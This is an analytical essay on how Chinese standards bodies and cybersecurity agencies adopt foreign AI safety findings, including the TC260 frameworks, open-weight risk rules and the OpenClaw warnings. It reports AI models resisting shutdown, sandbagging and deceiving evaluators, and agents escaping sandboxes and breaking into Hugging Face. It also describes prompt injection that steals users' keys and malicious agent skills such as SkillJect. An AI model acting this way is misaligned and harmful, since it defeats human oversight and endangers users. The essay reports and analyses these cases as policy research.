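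The METR citation is also relevant to the AI-45° Law, the rule that safety should keep pace with capability. Zhou Bowen illustrated the law in 2024 with a chart much like a 2023 METR chart. Shanghai AI Lab credits the law to a 2024 paper by Yang and colleagues, and elsewhere in the introduction it cites a METR publication from 2023. The lab therefore knew METR's work from that period by July 2025, but the citation does not show that Zhou knew it a year earlier.

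The lab, which is backed by the Chinese state, acknowledges Western work more openly when it comes to tools. Its main testing platform is its own OpenCompass, but it also ran American models on Inspect, free software from the British government's AI Security Institute. Inspect suits tests where a model has to use outside tools and work through several steps.

Some of the lab's seven risk areas appear to come from OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, which tracked cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. All four have close counterparts among the seven. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its tracked categories in April 2025, but the lab still included it when it published its results three months later. The simplest explanation is that the Shanghai team had planned its tests before OpenAI made the change. Chinese authorities' long-standing interest in anything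 that can sway public opinion would also be a reason to keep the category.

The Shanghai report uses at least one familiar label differently from Western companies. Those companies mostly use "AI R&D" for a model's ability to do the work of AI researchers and so speed up the development of its successors. In its table of experiments, the report describes "uncontrolled AI research and development" as a model that appears to share its developers' aims but secretly pursues another, its "mesa-objective". That term also comes from Western alignment theory, which uses it in the study of deceptive models. The lab's statement that no model crossed the yellow line for AI R&D therefore concerns a different risk from the one American companies assess under that heading.

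The project page for the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* defines loss of control as AI systems operating "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The International AI Safety Report, which an international group of experts under Yoshua Bengio published in January 2025, defines it in almost the same words. The match is too long to be a coincidence. The page gives no source for the definition, though named citation is the norm in the field.

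The phrase "red line" is less telling. Premier Li Qiang spoke at Davos in January 2024 of red lines that AI must not cross. A Chinese laboratory could have taken the name for its highest threshold from him, and officials would find it easier to accept than a company term such as "critical capability level". If the lab chose the phrase for that reason, it adapted a foreign practice to domestic political language, which is what Acharya means by localisation.

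In February 2026 the lab released version 1.5 of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), which updated five of the risk areas. For cyber offence, it added 17 difficult scenarios and a system in which attacking and defending models work against each other to find and repair weaknesses automatically. The lab and Concordia issued version 2.0 of the framework itself in July 2026.

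### Changing the rules for open weights

Western safety policies suit companies that keep their models on their own servers. Such a company can check who its customers are, block dangerous requests and withdraw a model that causes trouble. A developer can't do any of these things once it has published a model's weights. This is a serious problem for China, where leading developers publish the weights of many of their best models.

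*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by Concordia AI and Z.AI (formerly Zhipu), is a companion to version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework. It goes through that framework's six stages, from identifying risks to governance, and at each stage replaces the measures that depend on a developer's continued control of the model.

They name their foreign sources much more fully than the 2025 technical report did. Besides joint international reports, they cite Britain's AI Security Institute, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, the American standards agency NIST, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and the nonprofits Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and Partnership on AI.

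| Western source | What Tse and colleagues take from it |
|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, on managing open-weight risks | Much of the list of safeguards; they cite it eight times in the section on mitigation |
| OpenAI, on worst-case risks | The practice of training an open model for biological and cyber misuse before release, to see how dangerous it could become |
| Anthropic, on training data | Support for removing hazardous material before a model can learn it |
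| Meta's scaling framework | An admission that developers still have poor methods for monitoring open models after release |
| NIST, on monitoring | Support for the point that nobody can observe or recall downloaded copies |
| GovAI, on open-sourcing | Alternatives to full release, such as access for vetted researchers |
| EU Code of Practice | Duties for developers, and the rule that someone who changes a model enough becomes its provider |
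| Partnership on AI | The division of duties among developers, adapters, hosting services and application makers |

The paper's own contribution is mostly in its thresholds. It adds a fourth dimension, societal resilience, to the three in the 2025 framework. Resilience here means how well a society can withstand and recover from harm, for example through good cyber defences or compulsory checks on orders for synthetic DNA. A model crosses a threshold when its environment, the threats and its capability together exceed what society can absorb. An unchanged model could therefore be acceptable in one year and unacceptable in another.

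They also argue that the capability threshold for treating a model as dangerous should be lower for open models than for closed ones, because attackers can remove an open model's safeguards and one skilled team can publish the stripped version for everyone else. They therefore want assessors to judge an open model by the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of it. They call for an overall judgement and do not say how much lower the threshold should be.

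This worst-case approach fits poorly with *marginal risk*, another idea that Tse and colleagues borrow. In 2024 Sayash Kapoor and other researchers, most of them American, argued for judging open models by the danger they add to what people can already do with existing technology. Tse and colleagues use this to decide how much scrutiny a release needs. An open model that surpasses the best closed models should get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, one that equals them should get standard tests, and one well below them should get only a light check.

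The best closed models are mostly American, so under this rule American companies would help to decide how much testing a Chinese open model needs. Each time one of them released a stronger system, a Chinese model of fixed ability would fall further behind the frontier and qualify for less testing, though an attacker could do as much with it as before. A closed model that refuses to help with a weapon is also no substitute for an open one whose refusals the attacker has removed. The authors recognise part of the problem, warning that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases, and they want developers to review the thresholds from time to time.

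Their list of risks leaves out loss of control because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than closed release does. They say they will add it if such evidence appears. That may be a fair reading of the evidence, but the omission is odd in a document that stresses that nobody can take back an open model. If a model with hidden aims turned up on thousands of private machines, its developer could not switch it off.

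Z.AI had already tried a staged release with its GLM-5.3 model in August 2026. Citing the risk of misuse, it first gave the model to vetted security partners to test in controlled settings. It then opened wider access through its own servers, and published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse and colleagues present the release as an example of good practice, but Z.AI is one of the two organisations behind their document. Still, the release shows a Chinese developer using a method that Western researchers had been recommending since at least 2023.

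Even careful citations can mislead. The paper's reference list includes the same OpenAI study twice, once as a preprint and once as a page on the company's website, so one piece of evidence can look like two. The text attributes a recommendation on open models to version 2.0 of TC260's governance framework, but the reference is to version 3.0. The paper also supports its claim that nobody has yet set risk thresholds specific to open models with a document from July 2024, which was more than two years old when the paper cited it.

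### Citations in the other direction

Some evidence suggests that Western researchers use Chinese safety work in return. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, the American nonprofit that Hendrycks directs, put a ByteDance paper on its list of the year's best papers on machine-learning safety. The paper was about unlearning, or making a model forget dangerous knowledge. The ByteDance researchers were based in the United States, so the list is only modest evidence of Western interest in research done in China. The method also looks weaker now. Tse and colleagues cite later Western work in which researchers broke leading unlearning techniques by training the models on as few as ten unrelated examples.

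Zhou Bowen directs the lab that wrote *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025). On his Tsinghua University page, he says that international AI safety institutions have adopted the report and that later research cites it. He names neither the institutions nor the research, and "adopted" could mean anything from running the lab's tests to mentioning the report in a footnote.

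Joint work is better documented. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, coauthored *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), an Oxford-led paper. Stephen Casper, an American researcher, gave feedback on the open-weight framework, which cites at least six works he wrote or co-wrote. In cases like these, a citation may come from a conversation as much as from reading. These cases involve only a few people, and both involve Concordia, which works to connect the two communities.

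Concordia's database counts papers, not references, so it cannot show whether Western researchers cite Chinese safety papers less than they should. A fair test would compare China's share of the relevant papers with its share of the citations in American ones. If Chinese groups wrote a fifth of the papers but received a twentieth of the citations, that would suggest *home bias*, the tendency of researchers to cite their own compatriots. The comparison would have to cover safety papers alone, since China's share of all AI research could be different. It would also need a rule for which country to credit when, for example, Microsoft's Beijing laboratory publishes a paper on an Anthropic method.

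## How the national cybersecurity standards committee uses foreign findings

Chinese researchers usually name the foreign work they use, but TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, does not. Every September since 2024, it has published a new edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which pairs AI risks with countermeasures. The contents pages of the 2024 and 2026 editions show no reference list. To find a warning's source, readers have to compare its wording and date with what was public at the time.

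The CAC guided all three versions of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework*. Version 1.0 came out on 9 September 2024. The emergency response centre CNCERT/CC organised the drafting of version 2.0, released on 15 September 2025, according to a CAC statement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Sheehan and Singer (2025) report in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the acknowledgements include influential technical institutes, leading research laboratories, universities, and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. TC260 itself organised the work on version 3.0, which it released on 14 September 2026. The South Korean news site OhmyNews counts 26 contributing institutes, universities and companies.

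None of the three versions is law. The CAC called 2.0 a "technical document" of the committee. But Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained on state television after the release of 3.0 that a company takes a risk if it ignores the framework. Regulators can use it as a ruler to measure companies, he said, so companies first have to meet it themselves (杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) has the Chinese text). The English excerpts in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) include his point about regulators but omit the one about companies, which makes 3.0 sound more optional than it did in Chinese.

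### Loss of control moves up the list

Version 1.0 lists loss of control as its last risk, under "ethical risks", after discrimination and damage to the social order. The heading places it "in the future". In TC260's English text, "there is a risk" that AI will acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to seize control from humans. The Chinese text seems weaker, judging by the paraphrase in The Standard, in which such a future "could not be ruled out".

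Most of these ideas were common in Western writing by then, and Chinese officials could encounter them without reading English. In July 2024 the state news agency Xinhua published an article on AI agents that might deceive people and escape control. It mentioned the Harvard professor Jonathan Zittrain and a paper in *Science* by Bengio, Hinton, Yao and others, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. Self-awareness is an unusual item on TC260's list because Western safety researchers mostly argue that a system could escape control without it. The drafters were probably also influenced by more popular ideas about the danger. They proposed little to address it, and Concordia found that the technical measures in 1.0 were mostly not aimed at frontier risks.

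In version 2.0 of its framework, the committee added that AI might make a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence before it sought power. This is close to what Western writers have called an intelligence explosion since the 1960s. The idea also had a domestic source, since Gao Wen had made a similar argument in Chinese in 2021. Among the countermeasures in version 2.0, Sheehan and Singer quote a call for "circuit breakers and one-click control" in extreme situations, and for a system that leaves the final decision to humans.

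In 3.0, TC260 still lists AI escaping human control as a possible side effect on society. It also adds "behaviour deviates from expectations" to the faults of the models themselves, in the same group as hallucination. Under this heading, it says that a model may break rules to finish a task, take permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive its testers, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. This treats misbehaviour as a defect that engineers can look for in an existing model, as most Western testers also do.

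The preface to 3.0 has also changed in tone. The drafters say that AI has already begun to show a "self-accelerating" trend, in which models recursively improve themselves, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction will exceed human foresight and control. A summary printed with Thorbecke's English-language newspaper article, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), weakens the claim by saying that AI "may" show such a trend. In its 1.0 principles, TC260 promised timely action against risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights. In 3.0 it added risks to human survival and development.

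### An American definition in the first framework

The clearest borrowing in the three frameworks concerns weapons and dates from 2024. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that defined which AI models should concern the American government. Its tests included whether a model could substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and whether it could enable cyber operations through "automated vulnerability discovery and exploitation against a wide range of potential targets".

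Less than a year later, TC260 warned that AI could reduce the capability that "non-experts" need to "design, synthesize, acquire, and use" nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It then warned of cyber weapons that could attack "a wide range of potential targets" through "automatic vulnerability discovering and exploiting". The four verbs appear in the same sequence as in the order, and in both documents the cyber clause directly follows the weapons clause. TC260 is very unlikely to have arrived at this wording independently, though it could easily have had the same two worries.

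This is an unattributed paraphrase with a small adaptation. TC260 replaced radiological weapons with missiles, matching how Chinese export controls group nuclear, biological, chemical and missile items. The change therefore fits Acharya's idea of localisation, and in this case there is separate evidence that the drafters used the foreign text. They probably borrowed the wording in Chinese. The order has "barrier of entry", while the English version of 1.0 has the clumsier "capability requirements". A translator working from the American text would have had no reason to change the phrase.

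By 2025 Donald Trump had revoked Biden's order, and TC260 had turned to a different risk. Sheehan and Singer quote version 2.0 on "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of such weapons, both of which extremist groups might obtain through retrieval-augmented generation, where a model searches outside documents before answering. They think this may be the government's most detailed admission that training a modern model inevitably gives it some knowledge of this kind. But one of the countermeasures they quote, excluding sensitive weapons data from training, was already in version 1.0 in almost the same words, and it doesn't address documents that the model finds only after training.

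The drafters of version 3.0 kept the broad scope. According to OhmyNews, it covers all the disasters that American politicians debate, as well as several dangers that American documents omit, including threats to ideological security, cognitive warfare and the loss of cultural diversity. The drafters may not give the warnings they copied from abroad the same importance those warnings had in their home countries.

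### Faults on both sides of the open-model debate

In version 1.0, the drafters warned that flaws in a foundation model would pass to products built on it, but did not mention that anyone can download some of these models. In version 2.0, they wrote that open models would make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models". Sheehan and Singer call this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights, but they consider the remedy weak because TC260 asked only for stronger assessment of how flaws spread.

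The 2026 edition lists more problems, including two that Western researchers had been pointing out for years. TC260 says that others may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms, and that nobody can repair every copy once the model is released.

Just before this, however, the drafters list the faults of closed models. The vendor alone designs the safety mechanism, its rules are opaque, outsiders can hardly audit it, users cannot adjust it, and it is bad at telling one situation from another. The last two faults match a case from July 2026. The Standard reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face's staff analysed the intrusion with GLM-5.2, an open model from Z.AI, because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful for the work. A safety filter that cannot tell an investigator from an attacker is bad at telling situations apart.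 The drafters may have had this incident in mind, but the complaint is older than the incident and security researchers everywhere make it.

### Box One

Box One, on "unintended autonomous behaviour", is the part of 3.0 that most clearly relies on outside findings. TC260 credits all three of the box's claims to "relevant industry reports", but the Chinese word it uses for "reports", 报道, usually means news coverage, while a formal report would be 报告. If the drafters chose the word carefully, they were crediting journalists rather than laboratories. A Western research group's finding could then have reached the committee through a newspaper and then a Chinese technology site.

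#### Models that refused to stop

The first claim is that some models kept working after a user told them to shut down. In 2025 Palisade Research, an American nonprofit, reported that some of OpenAI's models had interfered with their own shutdown in tests. This is the most likely source of the claim, because news outlets in many countries covered the result and it remains the best-known finding of its kind.

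The drafters could also have taken this partly foreign idea from a Chinese source. The study of misbehaving agents by Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications and China Mobile also includes an agent that resisted an expected shutdown.

If Palisade is the source, its claim had changed by the time it appeared in the box. Palisade staged its test, but the box describes a "user" asking a model to close a "service", as if this had happened to a customer. TC260 doesn't say how often the models refused or what the testers had told them to do, and readers need those details to judge how worried to be.

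#### Models that hid what they could do

The second claim is that some models, once they detect a test, deliberately perform worse or cover up what they have done "to obtain a more favourable evaluation result". Western researchers call deliberate underperformance *sandbagging*. Apollo Research, a group in London, reported in December 2024 that several frontier models would do it in some circumstances, and other studies later found similar behaviour. Apollo has a link to Beijing's safety community through the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which lists both Charlotte Stix of Apollo and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI as contributors, but this doesn't show that TC260's drafters used Apollo's work.

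TC260's sentence is confusing because most readers would expect a model seeking a good result to try harder. The claim makes sense only for tests of dangerous abilities, where a low score makes the model look safe, and TC260 doesn't say this. The sentence also combines two findings, poor performance and a cover-up, that may have separate sources. Accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion described a cover-up. The local broadcaster 青州广电, in *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026), reports on a brief by a United Nations scientific panel in which OpenAI's agent deceives its evaluators and tries to hide its cheating. The panel published the brief on 21 September, a week too late to be a source for 3.0, but others had already described the events it reviewed.

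#### Models that left the test

The third claim, about models that broke out of a test, almost certainly refers to the Hugging Face intrusion. On 21 July OpenAI said that two of its models had carried out the attack during a test, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). By 10 August the OECD's incident monitor had an entry, *AI Models Escape Sandboxes, Launch Cyberattacks and Breach Security* (2026), on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot that had escaped from test environments. The motive given in the box, a better score, points to OpenAI's case. But Chinese nouns need not show whether they are singular or plural, so the sentence could describe one model or several.

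It is much harder to say which account the drafters read. The wording closely resembles Wang Lihong's warning of 1 September, and TC260 works under the CAC, so the immediate source may have been the committee's own regulator.

### Box Two

Box Two is about AI agents that carry out cyberattacks on their own initiative. In version 1.0, TC260 treated cyberattacks only as something people do with AI. Version 3.0 adds agents that have a legitimate task but overstep the rules and attack a system without being instructed to. In a serious case, this could cause a large incident with no warning. TC260 explains that such attacks become possible when agents have network access and can run programs, while the limits on their behaviour, their isolation and their monitoring are all too weak.

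TC260 says that advanced models have repeatedly completed simulated multi-step attacks by themselves, broken through the limits of test environments and connected to outside networks. It cites "related research and tests" as evidence, which is a more direct credit than the news coverage in Box One but no more specific.

The research on simulated attacks has no single likely source. Testers in several countries run such exercises, and Shanghai AI Lab added difficult cyber scenarios to its risk tests in February 2026, so the research could well be Chinese. The summer's incidents are the obvious candidates for the escapes, and two of them took place at or near Britain's AI Security Institute.

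Of the British cases, only that of Kimi K3, which researchers said had bypassed the institute's sandbox, fits the wording well. If the drafters had that case in mind, the "advanced models" in Box Two include a Chinese one. On 4 August the institute reported that agents had taken unauthorised action in the real world in 10 of 122 test runs, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. But the testers had deliberately allowed internet access in those runs, so the agents broke no limit by connecting to an outside network.

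### Matching the claims to sources

All the matches in this table are inferences. Confidence refers to the source given, and the time lag runs from its publication to the release of the framework.

| Claim | Probable source | Attribution in the text | Time lag | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0: AI could help non-experts with weapons and automate cyberattacks | Biden's executive order, October 2023 | None | 10 months | High |
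| Box One: some models refused to shut down | Palisade Research's tests, 2025 | "Relevant industry reports" | About 16 months | Fairly high |
| Box One: some models hid their ability or their actions under test | Apollo Research's tests, December 2024, or later studies | "Relevant industry reports" | Up to 21 months | Moderate for this line of research, low for any one paper |
| Box One: models left a test and entered real systems | OpenAI's statement on Hugging Face, July 2026 | "Relevant industry reports" | 8 weeks | High for the event, low for the account used |
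| Box Two: advanced models completed simulated multi-step attacks | Cyber tests by developers and public institutes, perhaps including Chinese ones | "Related research and tests" | Unclear | Low |
| Box Two: models got past test limits and reached outside networks | The Hugging Face and Kimi K3 incidents, July and August 2026 | "Related research and tests" | 8 weeks or less | Moderate |

The short lags at the bottom of the table show that the drafters were willing to change the text, or at least its examples, quite late. They do not show that TC260 now reads foreign research faster, because it publishes once a year, in cybersecurity week, and the July intrusion happened to come shortly before the deadline. A spectacular incident may also get into such a document more easily than a careful experiment, because every member of a large committee has heard of it.

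The drafters also write in Box One that such behaviour challenges the validity of safety evaluations, which is a problem for the rest of their system. Li Yangchun, from one of the two bodies that helped lead the drafting, told state television's news service that 3.0 combines company self-assessment, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. A model that recognises tests and hides its abilities could mislead all three, especially if they use similar tests.

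### Other official uses of the Hugging Face incident

Other parts of the Chinese state have named the company. The Ministry of State Security identifies OpenAI, its model GPT-5.6 Sol and Hugging Face in a post, and warns readers that an escaped AI may target their phones and computers next. The newsletter Sinocism publishes the post in an edited machine translation.

The named version is no more accurate. The ministry says the "testers" found that mainstream American models could not do the forensic work and had to turn to a Chinese open-source model. Elsewhere in the post, the same Chinese word (测试方) means the people who ran OpenAI's test. In fact, Hugging Face, the victim, used the Chinese model, and American models had proved less useful, not useless. The ministry's account implies that the American company that lost control of its AI then needed a Chinese model to find out what happened.

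The ministry concluded from the incident that autonomous AI is dangerous and that Chinese open models are useful for defence. Western safety researchers would accept the first conclusion, and many cybersecurity specialists would accept the second. The ministry made the second much more flattering to China just by changing, in its account, who used the model.

### Why TC260 names nobody

No foreign laboratory, company or paper is named in 1.0's list of risks, or in 3.0 from the preface through Box One and the opening of Box Two. Sheehan and Singer don't mention any in 2.0 either. The outside authority in 1.0 is Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, and the drafters say they wrote the framework to implement it.

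Political embarrassment is probably part of the reason the framework doesn't cite American laboratories. TC260 offers it to other countries in English as a Chinese contribution, and such citations would make it look less Chinese. Xi was also due to visit Washington later that month, so a standards committee had no reason to start a dispute with OpenAI. TC260 blames only "individual countries" even when it complains about export controls.

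But there is no general ban on foreign names. According to The Standard, the day before TC260 released 3.0, the state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in a government outlet that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. Two years earlier, Xinhua had named Zittrain and the researchers who wrote the *Science* paper as authorities.

House style explains more, because the same passages name no Chinese laboratory or company either, although the drafters could have cited Fudan's work on self-replication, and Moonshot's model was in the news. NIST, the American standards agency, does name its sources. It credits the OECD and the international standards body ISO for its definition of an AI system, and its 2024 guide to the risks of generative AI ends with a long list of references. TC260 could do the same, but it seems to write more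 like a Chinese ministry, whose policy papers cite leaders and earlier policies and treat facts about the world as common knowledge.

By September 2026 everyone in the field knew about Hugging Face, so expert readers lost very little when its name was left out. But readers who hadn't followed the research would not know what to look up for the claim about hidden abilities. The other boxes in 3.0 could help test whether house style explains the missing names. OhmyNews mentions cases about social networks for AI agents and about people who plant false information for chatbots to repeat. If TC260 names Chinese companies there, leaving out American ones would start to look political.

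### Beside the American framework

NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Sheehan and Singer, who date it to 2022, compare it with TC260's framework because both are voluntary, but their contents are not much alike. NIST describes a procedure in which an organisation assigns responsibility for risk, identifies, measures and manages the risks its systems pose, and decides for itself how much risk to accept. TC260's framework lists the risks and, since version 2.0, has included a five-level scale for grading them, from "low" to "extremely serious", as SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* explains. The names of the upper levels resemble the grades in China's emergency response law, so this part of the framework looks home-grown.

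In October 2026, Eurasia Review reports, NIST and two American security agencies addressed the problem in Box Two by issuing voluntary practices on "control incidents", in which a highly capable agent breaks the limits of its task or of human oversight without instruction from its operator or an attacker. This category is nearly the same as TC260's, which came about a month earlier. There is no sign that either side copied the other, and both had watched the same events over the summer.

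The documents differ most in what happens after publication. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards and rules much faster than the United States. Four months after version 1.0 came out, TC260 drafted a plan for the technical standards needed to implement it. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October 2025. Ten days after version 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading risks. According to AI Safety in China, risk grading was still one of the committee's priorities in April 2026, along with agent safety.

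China's top leadership now also uses the committee's vocabulary. TC260 added "derivative" risks as a category in 2.0, and in July 2026 Xi told a conference in Shanghai that the authorities should watch both the "intrinsic and derivative" risks of AI, Reuters reported. A committee that wants to turn Box One into a requirement will easily find political support. Writing the standard will be harder, because a standard on shutdown or concealment has to specify what instruction a tester gives, what counts as refusal and how many refusals are too many. Box One specifies none of this, so the drafters will have to go back to the original experiments or design their own.

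## How cybersecurity agencies and state testers turn foreign concerns into warnings, tests and standards

TC260 publishes its framework once a year, and it requires no immediate action. China's cybersecurity agencies and state testers work more directly with products. They warn users about particular software, test models, write technical standards and collect safety pledges from companies. In early 2026, many of them were dealing with one foreign product, an AI agent called OpenClaw.

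### The lobster warnings

The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025. Users install it on a computer and connect it to a language model and a messaging app. It can then read files, send email and run commands by itself, and users can extend it with plugins called skills. OpenClaw became very popular in China, where people call it "the lobster". By early February, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu were renting out servers to run it, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

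Foreign reports of serious problems were already public by then. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* (2026) says researchers at the security firm DepthFirst found a flaw in late January. Thailand's emergency response team warned on 4 February of more than 230 malicious skills that posed as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trading programs (ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026)). The same week, the security company Wiz said that Moltbook, a social network for OpenClaw agents, had exposed private data on thousands of people.

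On 5 February the Chinese industry ministry's vulnerability database, NVDB, issued an early warning that OpenClaw was open to attack under its default settings or when badly configured, and that the boundaries of what the agent should trust were unclear. The timing suggests that foreign reports prompted the alert, but its content doesn't match them closely. In CGTN's account, NVDB mentions neither a particular flaw nor the malicious skills, and it is CGTN that mentions Wiz, as background at the end of its article. Anyone who installed OpenClaw could have noticed its weak default settings without reading the foreign reports.

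CNCERT/CC, the national emergency response centre, issued a more specific warning on 10 March. It lists four risks, according to HK01's *OpenClaw被指藏多個安全風險 官方發布「國家級風險提示」*, which gives most of the text. Attackers can use *prompt injection*, hiding instructions in a web page so that an agent reading it hands over its user's keys. The agent may misunderstand a request and delete email or important business data. A skill may steal keys or install a back door. Attackers may also exploit flaws in OpenClaw itself.

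CNCERT/CC wrote that several skills "have been confirmed" (已被确认) as malicious or potentially unsafe, without saying who confirmed it, and that a number of flaws had become public. It did not claim to have found the skills or the flaws itself. ThaiCERT had issued its warning five weeks earlier. The CNCERT/CC notice very probably relied in part on others' findings, some of them foreign.

The notice's wording changed slightly in English. The Chinese text says that serious risks had "appeared" after people installed or used OpenClaw improperly. Global Times' *CNCERT issues risk alert on OpenClaw as AI agent goes viral* (2026) says improper use has led to "several cases" involving serious risks, which sounds more like a count of victims.

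The next day NVDB published "six dos and six don'ts" for OpenClaw ("lobster") users. 环球网's *工信部:使用“龙虾”“六要六不要”!* (2026) has the full text. NVDB wrote the advice with agent providers, vulnerability platforms and security firms, presumably all Chinese. It told users to follow OpenClaw's own security advisories as well as NVDB's. This was the closest it came to naming a foreign source.

One example in NVDB's advice is a financial agent that gets "out of control" (失控) and keeps placing orders because nobody built in a circuit breaker. The same Chinese word is commonly used for loss of control over advanced AI, but here it means an expensive malfunction that someone can stop by switching the agent off. Cybersecurity agencies were using this language for ordinary products months before TC260 described models that had broken out of their tests, so a Chinese warning about AI that is "out of control"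 is not necessarily based on Western theories about superintelligence.

#### Whose findings?

On 13 March a third agency, the police system's national cybersecurity notification centre, published figures on OpenClaw. It said its own monitoring had found more than 200,000 active installations worldwide, about 23,000 of them in China. As quoted in 中評社's *中國發布OpenClaw安全風險預警*, it gave no source for its other figures, which included 258 disclosed flaws, and malicious code in 336 of the 3,016 skills analysed on ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace for skills. The centre gives the share of skills with malicious code as 10.8%, but 336 out of 3,016 is 11.1%. It may have combined figures from two scans or made a mistake.

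Chinese universities were more open about their sources than the agencies were. XUJC's *OpenClaw安全性风险全链路分析及提示* (2026), on a college website, credits SecurityScorecard, an American company, for a count of more than 135,000 exposed installations. UCAS's *关于OpenClaw等开源AI智能体网络安全风险排查*, a checklist from the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, refers readers to the American government's vulnerability database for details of one flaw. Naming foreign sources on this subject was evidently not forbidden, so the agencies' silence looks like a matter of house style, which probably also explains TC260's silence.

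Some of the evidence was Chinese. According to AI Safety in China, researchers from CAICT, Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Nanjing University found and patched a flaw in OpenClaw, and the industry alliance under CAICT tested the security of cloud services that hosted it. The official response therefore drew on both foreign reports and Chinese tests, but the notices don't show how much came from each. Western security sites such as The Hacker News (2026) covered CNCERT/CC's notice as Chinese news, so foreign readers could mistake a finding first made abroad for a Chinese one.

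#### From an alert to general guidance

The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, published a "Safe Lobster Farming Manual" on WeChat on 17 March. Most of it repeated earlier advice, but the ministry also warned that an attacker could take over someone's lobster and use it to spread false information, as etnet's *【ＡＩ】國家安全部發布養殖手冊，讓「龍蝦」成遵規守紀「數字員工」* (2026) reports. This warning reflects the wide sense of *anquan*, which covers both hijacked computers and false rumours. The ministry also praised OpenClaw as an open-source "miracle" and hoped that lobsters would become law-abiding "digital employees".

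These warnings reached far more people than safety papers do. The manual's title drew over a million views on the social network Xiaohongshu, and WeChat users forwarded a *People's Daily* report on CNCERT/CC's notice more than 100,000 times.

On 22 March CNCERT/CC and an industry association issued longer guidance, with separate advice for individuals, companies, cloud providers and developers (Cui, *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks*, 2026). Nine days later TC260 opened a two-week consultation on a practice guide for "OpenClaw-type" agents (Digital Policy Alert, *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation on cybersecurity standard practice*, 2026). The final version came out on 1 July, and its title, as given in USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*, refers to intelligent agents in general. China went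 from an alert about one foreign program to guidance for the whole category in less than five months.

On 9 June CNCERT/CC issued another alert, this time about skills that promised to "jailbreak" a model (get round its safety limits) or earn money by mining cryptocurrency. It cited its own "comprehensive analysis" this time, according to 每日经济新闻's *国家互联网应急中心提醒：部分智能体技能包（Skills）存在越狱和挖矿风险* (2026). It told users and operators to check where skills came from and monitor what they did. Monitoring is probably the more useful precaution, because malicious skills can look harmless. *SkillJect*, a technical paper highlighted in Concordia AI's newsletter that spring, describes an automated attack that hides malicious code in a skill's helper scripts and puts innocent-looking instructions in its documentation. The attack worked 95% of the time across four language models, compared with 11% for a crude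 version.

In July NVDB issued the same kind of alert about Claude Code, a programming tool made by the American AI company Anthropic. It said that some versions contained a mechanism for identifying Chinese users and sent information about their region and proxy servers to a remote server. 动静新闻's *工信部发布提示：美国AI编程工具Claude Code存在安全风险隐患* (2026) gives the affected versions and the advice to avoid them. The Chinese sentence about the discovery has no subject, so it does not show whether the ministry's own staff found the mechanism. Anthropic is also one of the companies whose safety policies state testers have recommended to Chinese developers. A Chinese official can treat Anthropic as both an authority on AI risk and a source of risk without contradiction, since *anquan* means both "safety" and "security".

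### What CAICT reads and how it ranks the risks

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, names its sources more often. In November 2025 it published a long report on AI safety, whose four authors came from CAICT, the industry alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security. *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, an issue of the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, picks out several foreign references. CAICT cites Stanford University's AI Index and JailbreakRadar, a study by the German research centre CISPA of attacks on language models. It also uses a list of ten critical vulnerabilities in language models from OWASP, an international nonprofit for software security. Tencent's research institute had used the same list.

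Ding argues that references like these show how closely Chinese policymakers follow developments abroad. That seems fair, but two of the three concern ordinary security, and the third, to a Stanford report, is an odd fit. CAICT cites the report in a passage on "value alignment lapses" for its comparisons of models with people on benchmarks, which measure a model's capabilities rather than its values.

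Some of CAICT's examples came from popular culture. The report describes a game in which DeepSeek's model persuaded ChatGPT that the rules had changed, made a series of illegal moves and won. CAICT says the game was Chinese chess, but Ding thinks it was a game of international chess that a popular YouTube chess channel had covered.

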